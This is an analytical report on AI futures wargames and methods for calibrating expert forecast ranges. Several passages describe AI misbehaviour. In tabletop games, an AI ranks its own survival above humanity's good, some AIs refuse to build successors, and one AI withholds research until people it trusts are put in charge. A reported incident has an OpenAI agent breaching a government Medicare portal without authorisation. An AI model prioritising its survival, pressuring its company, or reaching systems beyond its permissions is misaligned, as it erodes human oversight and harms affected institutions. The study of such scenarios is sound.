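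An exercise can also leave out the outcomes that disagreements among its participants could lead to. In "Two Moonshots", China launches a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, within a year. An American company then says it has reached AGI and asks for government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that, across six runs, participants who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried most about the technology itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. These policies could lead to very different worlds by 2030, but the exercise ends once participants have given their advice, so it shows neither world.

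By late 2025, RAND researchers had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios, with an aim that RAND's Rich Girven described as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds, but the range of crises covered depends on the nine scenarios. With nine scenarios drawn at random from all possible AI crises, the next real crisis would have an 80% chance of falling between the mildest and the most severe. RAND instead selects acute emergencies, so smaller incidents are likely to fall below the range.

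### Playing out AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sets the pace of AI in advance in its wargames but lets players change what happens next. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler describes an afternoon in which a dozen people played the president, the AI safety community and others while AI advanced as quickly as in *AI 2027*. Adler played the AI, and a dice roll determined its values. The resulting AI was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good.

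Rolling dice for the AI's values widens the range of outcomes. Researchers don't know what a very capable AI would want, and a designer with a firm opinion could easily have written it into every game. *AI 2027* has only two endings, but the exercise can reach others.

In a session listed by the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance as *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, the game begins in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that can work like a remote employee. Each half-hour turn covers one to three months, so a session of three to four hours reaches at most about two years ahead. A facilitator called "Reality" plays every actor not assigned to a participant and rolls dice when a result is uncertain.

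The stated aim is to build the most plausible future. A group that succeeded would leave out the unusual actions that nearly every real future contains. Dice rolls restore some of them, but only when the facilitator recognises that a result is uncertain.

A game's starting conditions can affect the outcome more than anything the players do. One participant compared two versions of the game. In the first, a cautious and competent American government led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the cautious and competent power, and the AIs won easily. The second game started only about nine months before superintelligence, so China had little time, and it had little to offer a country with far more computing power. The organisers produced nearly the whole range of outcomes, from success to disaster, mainly by changing which country was cautious.

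Players have also surprised the organisers. In one session, misaligned AIs refused to build more capable successors because they did not expect to be able to control them. In another, an AI stopped contributing to research until the company put people the AI trusted in charge. Few people would think of these outcomes when working from a fixed timetable or a two-turn script. They show the advantage of having someone play the AI, but not how likely a real AI would be to behave this way.

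The three families of exercise leave different things open.

| Feature | Intelligence Rising | RAND's Day After exercises | AI Futures Project's exercises |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | A race between two states and two companies | A scripted emergency | AI about to speed up its own development |
| Players' moves | Policy actions and research | Advice to a head of government | Whatever their actor might realistically do |
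| What follows | Dice and the facilitator's rulings | A second turn written in advance | The facilitator's rulings, sometimes dice |
| Can vary between runs | Leaders, alliances, treaties, accidents | Diagnoses and recommendations | The AI's values, political choices, who ends up in control |
| Largely fixed | Cast and technology tree | The crisis and how it develops | The starting point and the pace of AI |

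### The scripts and the events of 2026

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent reached both public and non-public files. It had found a way to make the server run instructions without a private account or password.

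The Australian government did not notice the breach described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which compiles a timeline from press reports and OpenAI's own account. OpenAI discovered the breach in mid-August while reviewing its agents' past activity. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that received the email contacted the national cybersecurity authorities on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

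Robot Insurgency, which RAND published eight months before the breach, anticipated part of this because its attackers were AI agents acting outside human control. But in its script, the damage is obvious at once and the culprit becomes known a week later, whereas nobody in the Australian government knew of an incident until they received a message that named the culprit. The participants' main request was for a faster way to identify attackers, which would have done little for a government that did not know it had been attacked.

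The format makes such a delay hard to represent. Ministers can't meet until someone has a reason to call a meeting. If each turn lasted a week, like the gap between the two turns of Robot Insurgency, an 84-day delay would leave the government players with nothing to do for 12 turns. In the early version of Intelligence Rising, where turns lasted a year or two, the whole delay would fit inside one turn and probably disappear. It could also fit inside the longest turns of the AI Futures Project's game, although a facilitator there could choose to reveal it later. No one would play Australia in any of these games, either.

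The European exercises came closer to the political problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In the scenario, criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks, and in the second turn a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download. The officials found that they depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and they wanted developers to share information with governments regularly.

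The findings appeared on 1 July, after the breach but more than two months before Australia heard about it, so hindsight can't explain the match. The relationship between government and developer matched, but the event was different. FlowGPT caused a highly visible crisis through criminal misuse, whereas the Australian breach was quiet and involved no criminals. A narrow script can therefore still reveal something a government needs, but it is less useful for judging what kind of trouble to expect or how long it might go unnoticed.

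A second incident fits Robot Insurgency better. In July a swarm of AI agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm"* describes the agents' ability to share information with one another, and Basu (2026), in *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, ranks the hack among the most consequential shocks in the history of AI. The incident was far smaller than RAND's imagined attack, but it prompted the review in which OpenAI found the Medicare breach, a consequence that none of RAND's published scripts includes.

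All four RAND scripts discussed here open with an event governments can't miss: a deadly cyberattack, a giant state programme, a wave of crime or a pandemic. This is a sensible choice for practising decisions in two hours, because a less obvious opening would leave little time for discussion. But an official who has attended all four might reasonably but wrongly conclude that an AI emergency will be obvious from the start.

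### What role play predicts well

Role play has a good record at forecasting decisions in conflicts. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (2005), Kesten Green tested it on eight real conflicts whose outcomes the participants did not know. Some people acted out the parties and negotiated until they reached a decision. Others read the same material and picked the decision they expected from a short list. The role players' decisions matched the real one 62% of the time, compared with 31% for game theorists and 32% for students using unaided judgement.

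The role players were students, so expertise does not explain their success. Avin and colleagues attribute the result to how hard it is for one person to think through several opponents' reactions. Telling someone to imagine another person's position isn't enough, whereas an actual opponent can reject an offer or walk out. Avin and colleagues also cite experiments in which people given the same data made different forecasts depending on their assigned role. Those biases can help in a game because the real parties have them too.

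Green's result is a reason for AI exercises to have one person play China and another play a company chief, instead of asking a panel what each would do. But the score measures how often role plays end in the decision that was actually made, so it doesn't show that the spread of outcomes across games is right.

Suppose a dispute could end in a settlement, a strike or a court case, with real probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A role play that always ended in a settlement would match the actual decision 60% of the time. One that reproduced the real probabilities exactly would match it only

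0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 46%

of the time. The role play with no spread at all gets the better score, although a union that relied on it would never prepare for a strike. A high match rate is therefore compatible with a range that is much too narrow.

To test whether the spread of simulated outcomes is realistic, researchers would have to run each conflict many times and compare the share of runs that produced each decision with what happened. Decisions that appear in 60% of runs should match the real decision about 60% of the time, and those that appear in 10% should match about 10% of the time. Eight conflicts are too few for this test because rare decisions would hardly ever come up.

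Predicting a whole AI future is also much harder than predicting a single decision. Green's participants had a defined dispute and a few possible decisions. If an AI future depended on five such decisions, and role players had an independent 62% chance of getting each one right, they would get all five right only 9% of the time. That is still far better than the 0.3% that five forecasts at 31% would give, but it means any single game, however well played, will probably end differently from the real future.

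### Why agreement between games is weak evidence

When game after game ends in a race, the reason may be that the real world offers few alternatives, or that the rules, rulings and choice of players push every group towards the same ending. Suppose someone thinks the two explanations equally likely, and expects a record like that of Intelligence Rising's 43 games 95% of the time under the first and 80% of the time under the second. After seeing the record, they should put the first explanation at 54%, up only slightly from 50%, because the record was almost as likely under the second explanation as under the first.

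More games of the same kind add little information because their results are probably correlated. If the results of any two games had a correlation of 0.3, 43 games would provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is unlikely to be close to zero because the games use one technology tree, three facilitators and similar players.

Agreement between different organisations' games would normally be stronger evidence, but these games also share assumptions. Intelligence Rising, Two Moonshots and the AI Futures Project's exercise all give leading roles to the United States, China and an American AI company. Rivalry between the two countries then appears in all three, as it would even if the designers had overestimated its importance. The same rivalry would be more informative if it emerged in a game whose players had to decide which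 countries mattered.

A single unusual run can be more informative than many similar ones. When an AI player refuses to build its successor, the organisers learn that their rules allow a future they had not considered, and they can then ask how likely it is. An ending that never appears is harder to interpret. It might be one that no sensible group would choose, or the script, the facilitator or the time limit might have prevented groups from choosing it.

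## Ways to elicit ranges that hold the truth more often

The numbers in a scenario and the odds in a game both come from somebody's judgement of how far things could go. That judgement depends partly on how a facilitator asks for it, so researchers have tried many ways of asking. They have also tried scoring the answers, combining them and using past errors to correct them.

### One AI quantity, from first question to distribution

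In fractile elicitation, a facilitator asks an expert for values at fixed probabilities, such as the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. In the example below, an invented expert gives invented answers about the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2027. That run rate was about $131 billion in late autumn 2026.

1. **Define the quantity.** The facilitator specifies December's revenue times twelve, with each company's figure counted as the company reports it.
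2. **Ask for reasons.** Before giving any number, the expert lists what could make revenue very low, such as a price war, and very high, such as agents replacing whole departments.
3. **Ask for the ends.** The expert sees a 10% chance of revenue below $180 billion and a 10% chance of revenue above $400 billion.
4. **Bisect.** The expert thinks revenue is equally likely to be above or below $260 billion. If it turned out to be below $260 billion, the expert would split that case at $220 billion. The upper half splits at $320 billion.
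5. **Reverse the question.** The facilitator now fixes the value and asks for the probability. The expert gives a 12% chance of revenue below $150 billion and a 10% chance of revenue above $500 billion.
6. **Resolve the contradictions.** Someone who sees a 12% chance of less than $150 billion can't also see only a 10% chance of less than $180 billion. The facilitator offers a choice between a prize if revenue ends below $180 billion and the same prize on a wheel that pays out 10% of the time. The expert prefers the bet on revenue, so $180 billion is too high for the 10th percentile. They lower the figure until the expert has no preference, and repeat this for the other percentiles.

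| Percentile | First answer | Final answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10th | $180 billion | $140 billion |
| 25th | $220 billion | $195 billion |
| 50th | $260 billion | $260 billion |
| 75th | $320 billion | $350 billion |
| 90th | $400 billion | $500 billion |

Joining the final points gives a distribution that can be used to find other probabilities, such as a roughly 38% chance that revenue exceeds $300 billion. One or two more questions, such as one about revenue of $1 trillion, would fill in the tails.

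Many guides tell facilitators to ask for the extremes before the best guess, because people might otherwise anchor on the guess. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested this in three experiments with 550 people. Some questions had answers that nobody could look up, such as the share of survey respondents who had petted a cat in the last three days. Ranges were about 40 points wide on a 100-point scale whichever question came first. After conversion to 80% intervals, they contained the truth 62–67% of the time, and the order made no significant difference. In an older experiment by Block and Harper, writing down a best guess first improved calibration. Asking for the extremes first does no harm, but it can't be relied on to widen the ranges.

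Bisection only requires people to judge even odds, but it widens the range slowly. The quartiles enclose 50% of the probability, another round of halving raises that to 75%, and one more raises it to 87.5%. Each answer also starts from the previous one, so a mistake near the middle affects the ends. Even the quartiles can be too close together. When Alpert and Raiffa asked students for quartiles, twice as many true values fell outside the range between them as inside it.

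The reversed question in step 5 has better support. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) note in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people's probability judgements are often fairly realistic, while the intervals they produce are extremely overconfident. Juslin's account of small remembered samples predicts this difference. The method's weakness is that the facilitator picks the values, and an expert who hears of nothing above $500 billion may conclude that higher figures aren't worth considering. At least one value should therefore look absurd.

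### Changing what the question asks for

Asking for each bound separately modestly reduced overprecision in Soll and Klayman's 2004 experiment, but it doesn't always help. In *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010), 103 people predicted the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. The true temperature fell inside 74% of the ranges, both when people were asked for a 90% range and when they were asked separately for the 5th and 95th percentiles. Mandel and colleagues describe a stronger version, in which different people answer the two questions. In an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen, the range between one group's lower bounds and another group's upper bounds was wider than the range people gave when asked for both.

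Haran and colleagues' remedy is SPIES (Subjective Probability Interval Estimates). Participants see all possible values divided into bins and assign the bins probabilities that add up to 100%. The analyst then forms a range by starting with the most likely bin and adding neighbouring bins until the total reaches 90%.

| Question | Participants | Hit rate, ordinary 90% range | Hit rate, 90% range from SPIES |
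| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Year each 20th-century US president was first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The weather results are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting one of a few days with similar temperatures. A hundred answers therefore tested the method against only a handful of outcomes. The questions about presidents are a better test, with 16 separate answers spread over a century. On those questions, the ranges doubled in width, from 18 years to 36, but still held the true answer less than 90% of the time.

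The analyst's choice of bins also affects the answer. In the Washington experiment, people who saw ten bins assigned probability to an average of 4.2 of them, while people who saw twenty used 6.4. Doubling the number of bins increased the number people used by only about half, so their ranges became narrower. An AI panel would probably give a narrower range for revenue with bins of $50 billion than with bins of $100 billion.

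A more basic objection is that people may put something in every bin because the form seems to require it. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, avoided this problem by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. In ten preregistered studies, people predicted quantities such as a basketball team's score. Some filled in bins, and then everyone said how likely their prediction was to be nearly right. Hu and Simmons expected filling in bins to reduce confidence, but it usually increased confidence. In the two basketball studies, people who filled in bins gave themselves a higher chance of being within five points of the score, by about 5 percentage points, than people who did not.

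Those studies also offer evidence that the form itself widens ranges. Some participants first ticked every range of scores they considered possible, then assigned probabilities to the bins. More than 60% of them assigned some probability to ranges they had not ticked.

Both findings can be true, because someone can put most of their probability near a best guess, feel surer of that guess when they see the result, and still give a little probability to other outcomes. A planner who needs a range can use SPIES even if its extra width is partly an artefact, provided the hit rate improves. But participants probably won't be more open-minded afterwards. Haran and colleagues found that people gave wider ordinary ranges after using SPIES (21 years instead of 16), but Hu and Simmons could not replicate the effect. Bins also don't remove overconfidence altogether. Soll and colleagues used them in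 the commuting experiments and still found confidence about 10 points too high.

Another approach is to show people an interval and ask how likely it is to contain the answer. Winman, Hansson and Juslin report in *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004) that this "almost abolished" the overconfidence people showed when they produced the same intervals themselves. They turned it into a procedure that adjusts the interval and repeats the question until the stated probability reaches a target. To get an 80% interval, a facilitator might start by showing a panellist $200–350 billion. If the panellist says 50%, the facilitator might widen the interval to $160–420 billion, which the panellist puts at 68%, and then to $140–500 billion, which reaches 80%. According to Haran and colleagues, these intervals were less overprecise than directly produced ones, but people went back to narrow ranges as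 soon as they were asked for a range in the usual way. Like SPIES, the procedure seems to improve the answer without changing how the person thinks.

In *More-Or-Less Elicitation*, people make repeated choices in a computer program instead of stating numbers. The program builds a range from every value that their choices have not ruled out. Across four experiments, including a forecasting task, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight methods of asking for estimates directly, and it improved people's best guesses. The main drawback for a workshop is that the panel needs the software.

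### Letting experts choose their own confidence

Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, developed a question with four steps.

1. Realistically, what is the lowest the value could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true value lies between your lowest and highest figures?

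The usual three-step version fixes the confidence level in advance, so the expert must find a range that fits it. Here the expert picks a natural range and then judges how likely it is to hold the truth, much as in interval evaluation.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the questions on 79 specialists, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates. The specialists' 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, which is unusually good for experts. The four-step version seemed to do better than the three-step one, but the estimate was so imprecise that the difference could have been close to zero.

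Experts choose different confidence levels, so an analyst has to convert their answers to a common one. The standard formula for the lower end is

new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

where B is the best guess, L the lowest figure, C the expert's confidence and S the level the analyst wants. The upper end works the same way. Suppose an expert gives $180 billion, $400 billion, a best guess of $260 billion and 60% confidence. To get an 80% interval, the analyst multiplies each distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives $153–447 billion.

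That isn't wide enough if the expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve. A central 60% interval reaches 0.84 standard deviations either side of the centre and an 80% interval reaches 1.28, so the interval should be widened by a factor of 1.52, not 1.33, to about $138–473 billion. The error shrinks when experts choose a confidence level close to the target. Mandel and colleagues' participants chose about 75% on average, and at that level the formula lowers the hit rate by only two or three percentage points, which explains little of their shortfall of 13 to 18 points.

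### Training people to be less sure

Training might change how people judge their own knowledge, which better questions don't do. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested a commercial course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts. The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated quizzes with feedback. Trainees learn to compare betting on their answer with betting on the spin of a wheel, and to assume that an answer is wrong and explain why. Before and after the course, the analysts gave 90% intervals for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 true-or-false statements about which of two cities was larger.

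The analysts started out overconfident on the intervals and improved a great deal. They were underconfident on the true-or-false statements at first, and the course made this worse. Analysts who improved a lot on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the training mostly made people less confident about everything and did not teach them to tell when they knew something.

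The spread of results after the course supports the same conclusion. Twenty of the 70 analysts got either all 20 intervals right or all 20 wrong. A calibrated person gets all 20 right 12% of the time, so we would expect about eight or nine of the 70 to do so. The course teaches people to start with extremely wide ranges, and some probably never narrowed them.

Encouraging general doubt is still useful for a panel about to give ranges for 2030, because overconfidence is the usual fault on such questions. But it might also make the panel too hesitant on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country will license AI models. The study can't show how long the effect lasts, since most analysts took the second test within five days, and it had no untrained group for comparison.

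### Scoring ranges so that honesty pays

The interval score for an 80% interval is its width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it, and lower is better. Here are the scores, in billions of dollars, for the revenue expert's first interval and the wider final one.

| Revenue at the end of 2027 | Score for $180–400 billion | Score for $140–500 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
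| $150 billion | 520 | 360 |
| $300 billion | 220 | 360 |
| $450 billion | 720 | 360 |
| $600 billion | 2,220 | 1,360 |

The narrow interval scores 140 points better than the wide one if revenue lands inside it, but scores worse if revenue misses it by more than $14 billion. The expert should choose between them based on how likely such misses seem.

Raising the top of the interval by $1 billion always adds one point to the expert's score, but saves ten points if revenue exceeds the new top. Raising it is worthwhile as long as the chance of that is above 10%, so the expert should stop at their honest 90th percentile. The same reasoning puts the bottom at their honest 10th percentile. Allen and colleagues call such a score consistent, meaning that the true percentiles give the lowest expected score.

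Padding doesn't pay, either. If outcomes follow a bell curve around the centre of the interval, the expected scores are as follows.

| Width of the 80% interval | Hit rate | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half the right width | 48% | 4.4σ |
| Right width | 80% | 3.5σ |
| Twice the right width | 99% | 5.2σ |

Doubling an 80% interval worsens its score more than halving it does. A planner who fears outcomes outside the range should therefore ask for 95% intervals, where the score multiplies each miss by 40, rather than encourage people to pad their 80% intervals.

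When forecasts cover quantities of very different sizes, scoring the logarithms stops the largest ones from dominating, because missing by a factor of two then carries the same penalty for a start-up as for OpenAI. Allen and colleagues also show how to split an average score into three parts, which reflect how hard the quantity was to predict, how well the forecaster told easy cases from hard ones, and how much poor calibration worsened the score. The split is useful because a panel that forecast a calm year may score well despite being badly calibrated. But the split requires many settled forecasts, and scoring does not improve a range for 2030 that nobody will check until then.

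### Giving more weight to experts with a record

Organisers who can't wait until 2030 can test experts on questions that already have answers. The mathematician Roger Cooke based his classical model on this idea. As *Expert Elicitation* explains, experts answer both the target questions and calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions and uses them to decide how much weight to give each expert.

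Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, describe the two scores that make up an expert's weight. Statistical accuracy measures how plausible the expert's results would be if the expert were well calibrated. Information measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are. The analyst multiplies the two scores, so an expert gains little from giving narrow ranges that miss the true values.

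The accuracy score penalizes poor calibration heavily. Suppose two experts give 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for ten calibration questions. A calibrated expert should have about 5% of the true answers fall below the lowest figure, 45% in each of the two middle ranges and 5% above the highest. The first expert has five in the lower middle range, four in the upper middle range and one above the highest figure. The second has two in each middle range and three beyond each end. Their accuracy scores are about 0.68 and 0.002. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first gets nearly 200 times the weight. In practice the model often relies on one or two people from a panel.

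Colson and Cooke review 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015 in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*. Weighting experts by performance did better than weighting them equally in 32 of the studies, but this comparison used the same questions that had set the weights, which favors performance weighting. The quantities the experts were asked to estimate would make a better test, but their true values usually stay unknown. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the calibration questions and test them on the rest. The decision analyst Robert Clemen argued in 2008, based on few studies, that the advantage did not persist in this kind of test. Later tests on more studies did find an advantage, but it was smaller and less consistent than the original comparison suggests.

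Weighting experts by performance may also improve best guesses. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) used the plain average of the experts' medians as their baseline. Weighting the medians by performance reduced prediction error by 43%. Combining the experts' whole distributions by performance and then taking the median reduced it by 58%.

Suitable calibration questions are the hard part for AI. An organiser could ask about last quarter's chip sales before the figures come out, but skill at short horizons may not carry over to 2030. The economists in the Philadelphia survey were too unsure about the next few months but too sure about the next two years. Ten questions are also too few to show reliably which experts are well calibrated. An expert whose 90% intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time will still get nine or ten out of ten right in 15% of tests. If all ten answers depend on the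 pace of AI progress and the year turns out to be fast, the expert who happened to expect that will get most of the weight.

### Combining ranges without losing the disagreement

However the panellists are weighted, the analyst has to decide what to average. Suppose one panellist gives an 80% interval of $150–250 billion for revenue and another gives $400–500 billion. Averaging the lower ends and the upper ends gives $275–375 billion. If each panellist's uncertainty follows a bell curve, each sees less than a 3% chance that revenue will fall in that range.

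Alternatively, the analyst can average the probabilities. For each possible revenue figure, the analyst averages the two panellists' probabilities that revenue will be below it, then reads the 10th and 90th percentiles off the combined distribution. This gives a range of about $167–483 billion, which covers most of what each panellist expects. It also includes the values between their two estimates, which neither considers likely, because a single interval can't show two separate peaks.

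The combined distribution is wider because it counts disagreement as uncertainty:

combined variance = average of the experts' variances + variance of their means

Averaging fractiles leaves out the second term. In the example, the standard deviation is $39 billion for each panellist and for the averaged fractiles, but $131 billion for the combined distribution.

Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, checked how averaging experts' quantiles affects calibration in 49 studies. The averaged quantiles failed a test of accuracy at the 5% level in 28 of them, whereas a calibrated method should fail in two or three.

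Kenneth Lichtendahl and colleagues defend averaging fractiles in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* They show that it gives the same mean as averaging probabilities but always a lower variance. If each expert is already well calibrated, averaging probabilities produces a range that is too wide, so the narrower one may be better. The choice depends on why the experts disagree. If they have seen slightly different data about the same trend, their differences are largely noise, which averaging fractiles removes. If one expects AI progress to continue and another expects it to stall, their disagreement is part of the uncertainty, and averaging fractiles produces a forecast of moderate progress that neither holds.

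Neither method can add a possibility that everyone missed. If every panelist answers $150–250 billion, every way of combining the answers gives that same range.

### Correcting ranges with past errors

With a long enough record of past forecasts, an analyst can estimate uncertainty from experts' errors instead of relying on what they say about it. In *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017) did this for 18 quantities in the US Energy Information Administration's annual outlook, such as oil prices and electricity sales.

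For each quantity, they collected the errors of earlier outlooks, separately for forecasts one year ahead, two years ahead and so on. They used percentage errors for most quantities and logarithmic errors for prices, which can rise much further than they can fall. They then drew a bell curve around the agency's new central forecast, with the same standard deviation as those errors.

To test the method, Kaack and colleagues used errors from before 2003 to build bell-curve ranges for outlooks published from 2003 to 2014. These ranges beat the agency's scenarios on nearly every quantity. On average, the range between the agency's lowest and highest scenarios contained 14% of the actual values. The range across three scenarios drawn at random from the real possibilities would have contained the outcome half the time.

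Moving the central forecast to correct for past bias usually made it worse, with coal production and household energy use the main exceptions. An agency whose forecasts had been too high could not assume that the next one would be too. The size of past errors was a better guide to future errors than their direction, which is good evidence that the scenarios were too narrow and not just badly placed.

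A panel with a record of intervals can use the same idea in a simpler form. If its intervals are centred correctly and errors follow a bell curve, the stretch it needs is

stretch = z(stated probability) / z(hit rate)

where z(p) is the number of standard deviations either side of the centre that enclose a share p of outcomes. For 80% intervals that contained the truth 48% of the time, this is 1.28/0.64, so the panel should double their width.

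Revenue grows by multiples, so the interval should be widened on a ratio scale. On that scale, the interval $180–400 billion has its centre at $268 billion and extends by a factor of 1.49 in each direction. Doubling the width means squaring that factor to get 2.22, which gives a range of about $121–596 billion.

The stretch is only as reliable as the hit rate used to calculate it. If the 48% comes from 12 hits in 25 independent forecasts, the panel's long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 68%. The correct stretch would then lie between 1.3 and 3.6, and the top of the revenue range between about $450 billion and $1.1 trillion. *Debiasing Expert Overconfidence* (Clemen and Lichtendahl, 2002) proposes a Bayesian model for correcting experts' percentiles. A model of this kind can start from what is known about experts in general and give the panel's own record more weight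 as it grows, but with 25 forecasts the result would still depend heavily on the starting assumption.

Widening a range is also the wrong fix when its centre is in the wrong place. An analyst who knows only that 48% of the ranges held the truth will double their width, even if the width is right and the centres are 1.3 standard deviations too low.

| Treatment of the misplaced interval | Width | Hit rate | Expected score |
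| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it alone | 2.6σ | 49% | 6.7σ |
| Double its width | 5.1σ | 90% | 5.6σ |
| Move its centre up by 1.3σ | 2.6σ | 80% | 3.5σ |

Doubling a range's width helps, but moving its centre helps far more if the past bias continues. The energy record suggests that it often doesn't, and the evidence from AI forecasts is mixed. Superforecasters underestimated AI progress in 2022 and again three years later, so correcting for their first errors would have improved their later forecasts. But the same correction would have worsened Todd's revenue forecast for 2026, which already looks too high.

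Forecasters have little AI data for either correction. Kaack and colleagues considered about 30 annual outlooks a very small sample, and AI forecasters have only a few years of comparable forecasts. Errors within a year tend to go in the same direction, and the measures change, as METR's did in 2026. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones. Errors from 2023, when companies were selling chatbots, may be a poor guide to how wrong forecasts will be once AI does much of the research.

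The past errors used to adjust ranges have to come from people who answered the same kind of question under the same rules, so a panel that changes its questions can no longer use some of its record. If ordinary range questions led to a 48% hit rate and the facilitator switches to bins, doubling the new ranges would correct twice for the same fault. If experts know that an analyst will stretch their ranges, some may also widen them in advance, while others may leave the widening to the analyst.

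## How to design AI futures exercises and wargames

### Start from the purpose

How wide an exercise needs to be depends on what its organisers want from it.

| Purpose | What the exercise has to cover | What its report may claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train officials | One crisis, in enough detail to practise on | What these officials did and what they lacked |
| Find policy options | Conditions under which current plans fail, likely or not | That a plan fails under stated conditions |
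| Estimate what may happen | Most of the probability, on every variable that matters | Ranges with probabilities, for others to score |

A narrow script is right for training. In the three European exercises about criminals misusing a government-backed AI model, Shamir and colleagues found that officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as one. This finding supports the claim that these officials lacked a threshold, but not that this kind of attack is the most likely or that a threshold matters more than learning about quiet breaches. Agreement across three countries is also weak evidence about other governments. If a third of governments already had good thresholds, three picked at random would all lack them about 30% of the time.

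Repeating one script can also help organisers find policy options. In RAND's ten runs of a pandemic scenario, Shenk and colleagues found that recommendations depended on whether participants thought AI only amplified existing biological threats or changed their nature. The disagreement was easy to see because every group faced the same virus. But a ministry that later uses the script as its list of biological risks is using it for the purpose in the table's last row.

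### Eight steps

Suppose a government is deciding whether to create a unit to investigate AI incidents, and wants to run an exercise to estimate what the unit might face.

1. List the variables that could change the decision. Here they might be how capable AI is, how far behind the best freely downloadable models are, how long incidents stay hidden and how much voters care.
2. Before anyone sees a script, ask each participant privately for percentiles of every variable, then average the participants' probabilities.
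3. Choose starting conditions spread across the resulting ranges.
4. Reserve some probability for outcomes nobody listed, and let an outsider write an event for one of the runs.
5. Vary the scripts, the facilitators and the players' backgrounds between runs.
6. When the result of a move is uncertain, state the odds and then roll dice.
7. After the game, privately ask the participants for the same percentiles again.
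8. Publish the ranges with a date and a rule for settling each one, and score them when the date arrives.

The fourth step is the hardest to quantify, but the organisers' own record offers a rough guide. If 5 of the last 20 major AI events were missing from all their lists, they might reserve a quarter of the probability for unlisted outcomes, though with so few events the right share could be anywhere from about 10% to 50%.

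*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible AI disasters into those that have happened, those somebody has imagined and those nobody has imagined. Writing a scenario moves a disaster from the last group to the middle one. Under the paper's proposal, one team would write the scenarios and a separate team, working like insurance underwriters, would estimate their probability and cost. That seems sensible, since someone who has spent a week making a story believable is badly placed to judge its probability. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. The government has given them a detailed scenario of a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, including the street corner and wind speed, and asked them to estimate their losses. The argument for using this method with AI is based on a mathematical model rather than a trial.

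There is better evidence for the sixth step. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) had AI judges rule again on 378 player actions from nine games about an AI incident, using the original dice rolls. The judges either started from odds set by a rule, which they could adjust, or set the odds themselves. When the same judge ruled a second time, 3–6% of outcomes changed under the first method and 14–16% under the second, or about two versus six outcomes in a game of 42 actions. Switching to another company's AI changed only about three percentage points more outcomes than having the same judge rule again, and nine games are too few to be sure of even that increase.

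A facilitator who counts successes won't notice the problem. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the outcomes that the rulebook alone had produced, but the number of successful actions rose by only eight because most of the changes cancelled out. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings, so Epstein recommends reporting the number of rulings behind each conclusion. The experiment measured the consistency of AI judges, not their accuracy. Human facilitators probably also vary less when they start from stated odds, but that is an inference.

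Some professional wargamers have everyone write down the odds independently, reveal them together and use the median. This stops a senior official from setting the number for the whole room. They also record the spread as a sign of doubt, but in Epstein's test the spread among the AI judges did not indicate which rulings were fragile.

In the seventh step, the organisers should expect each group's answers to move towards the future it has just played, as the transport experts' judgements did. They should therefore pool all the groups' answers and also keep the answers from before the game. Scoring both sets will show whether playing improved the ranges or only moved them.

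### Six runs with six different starts

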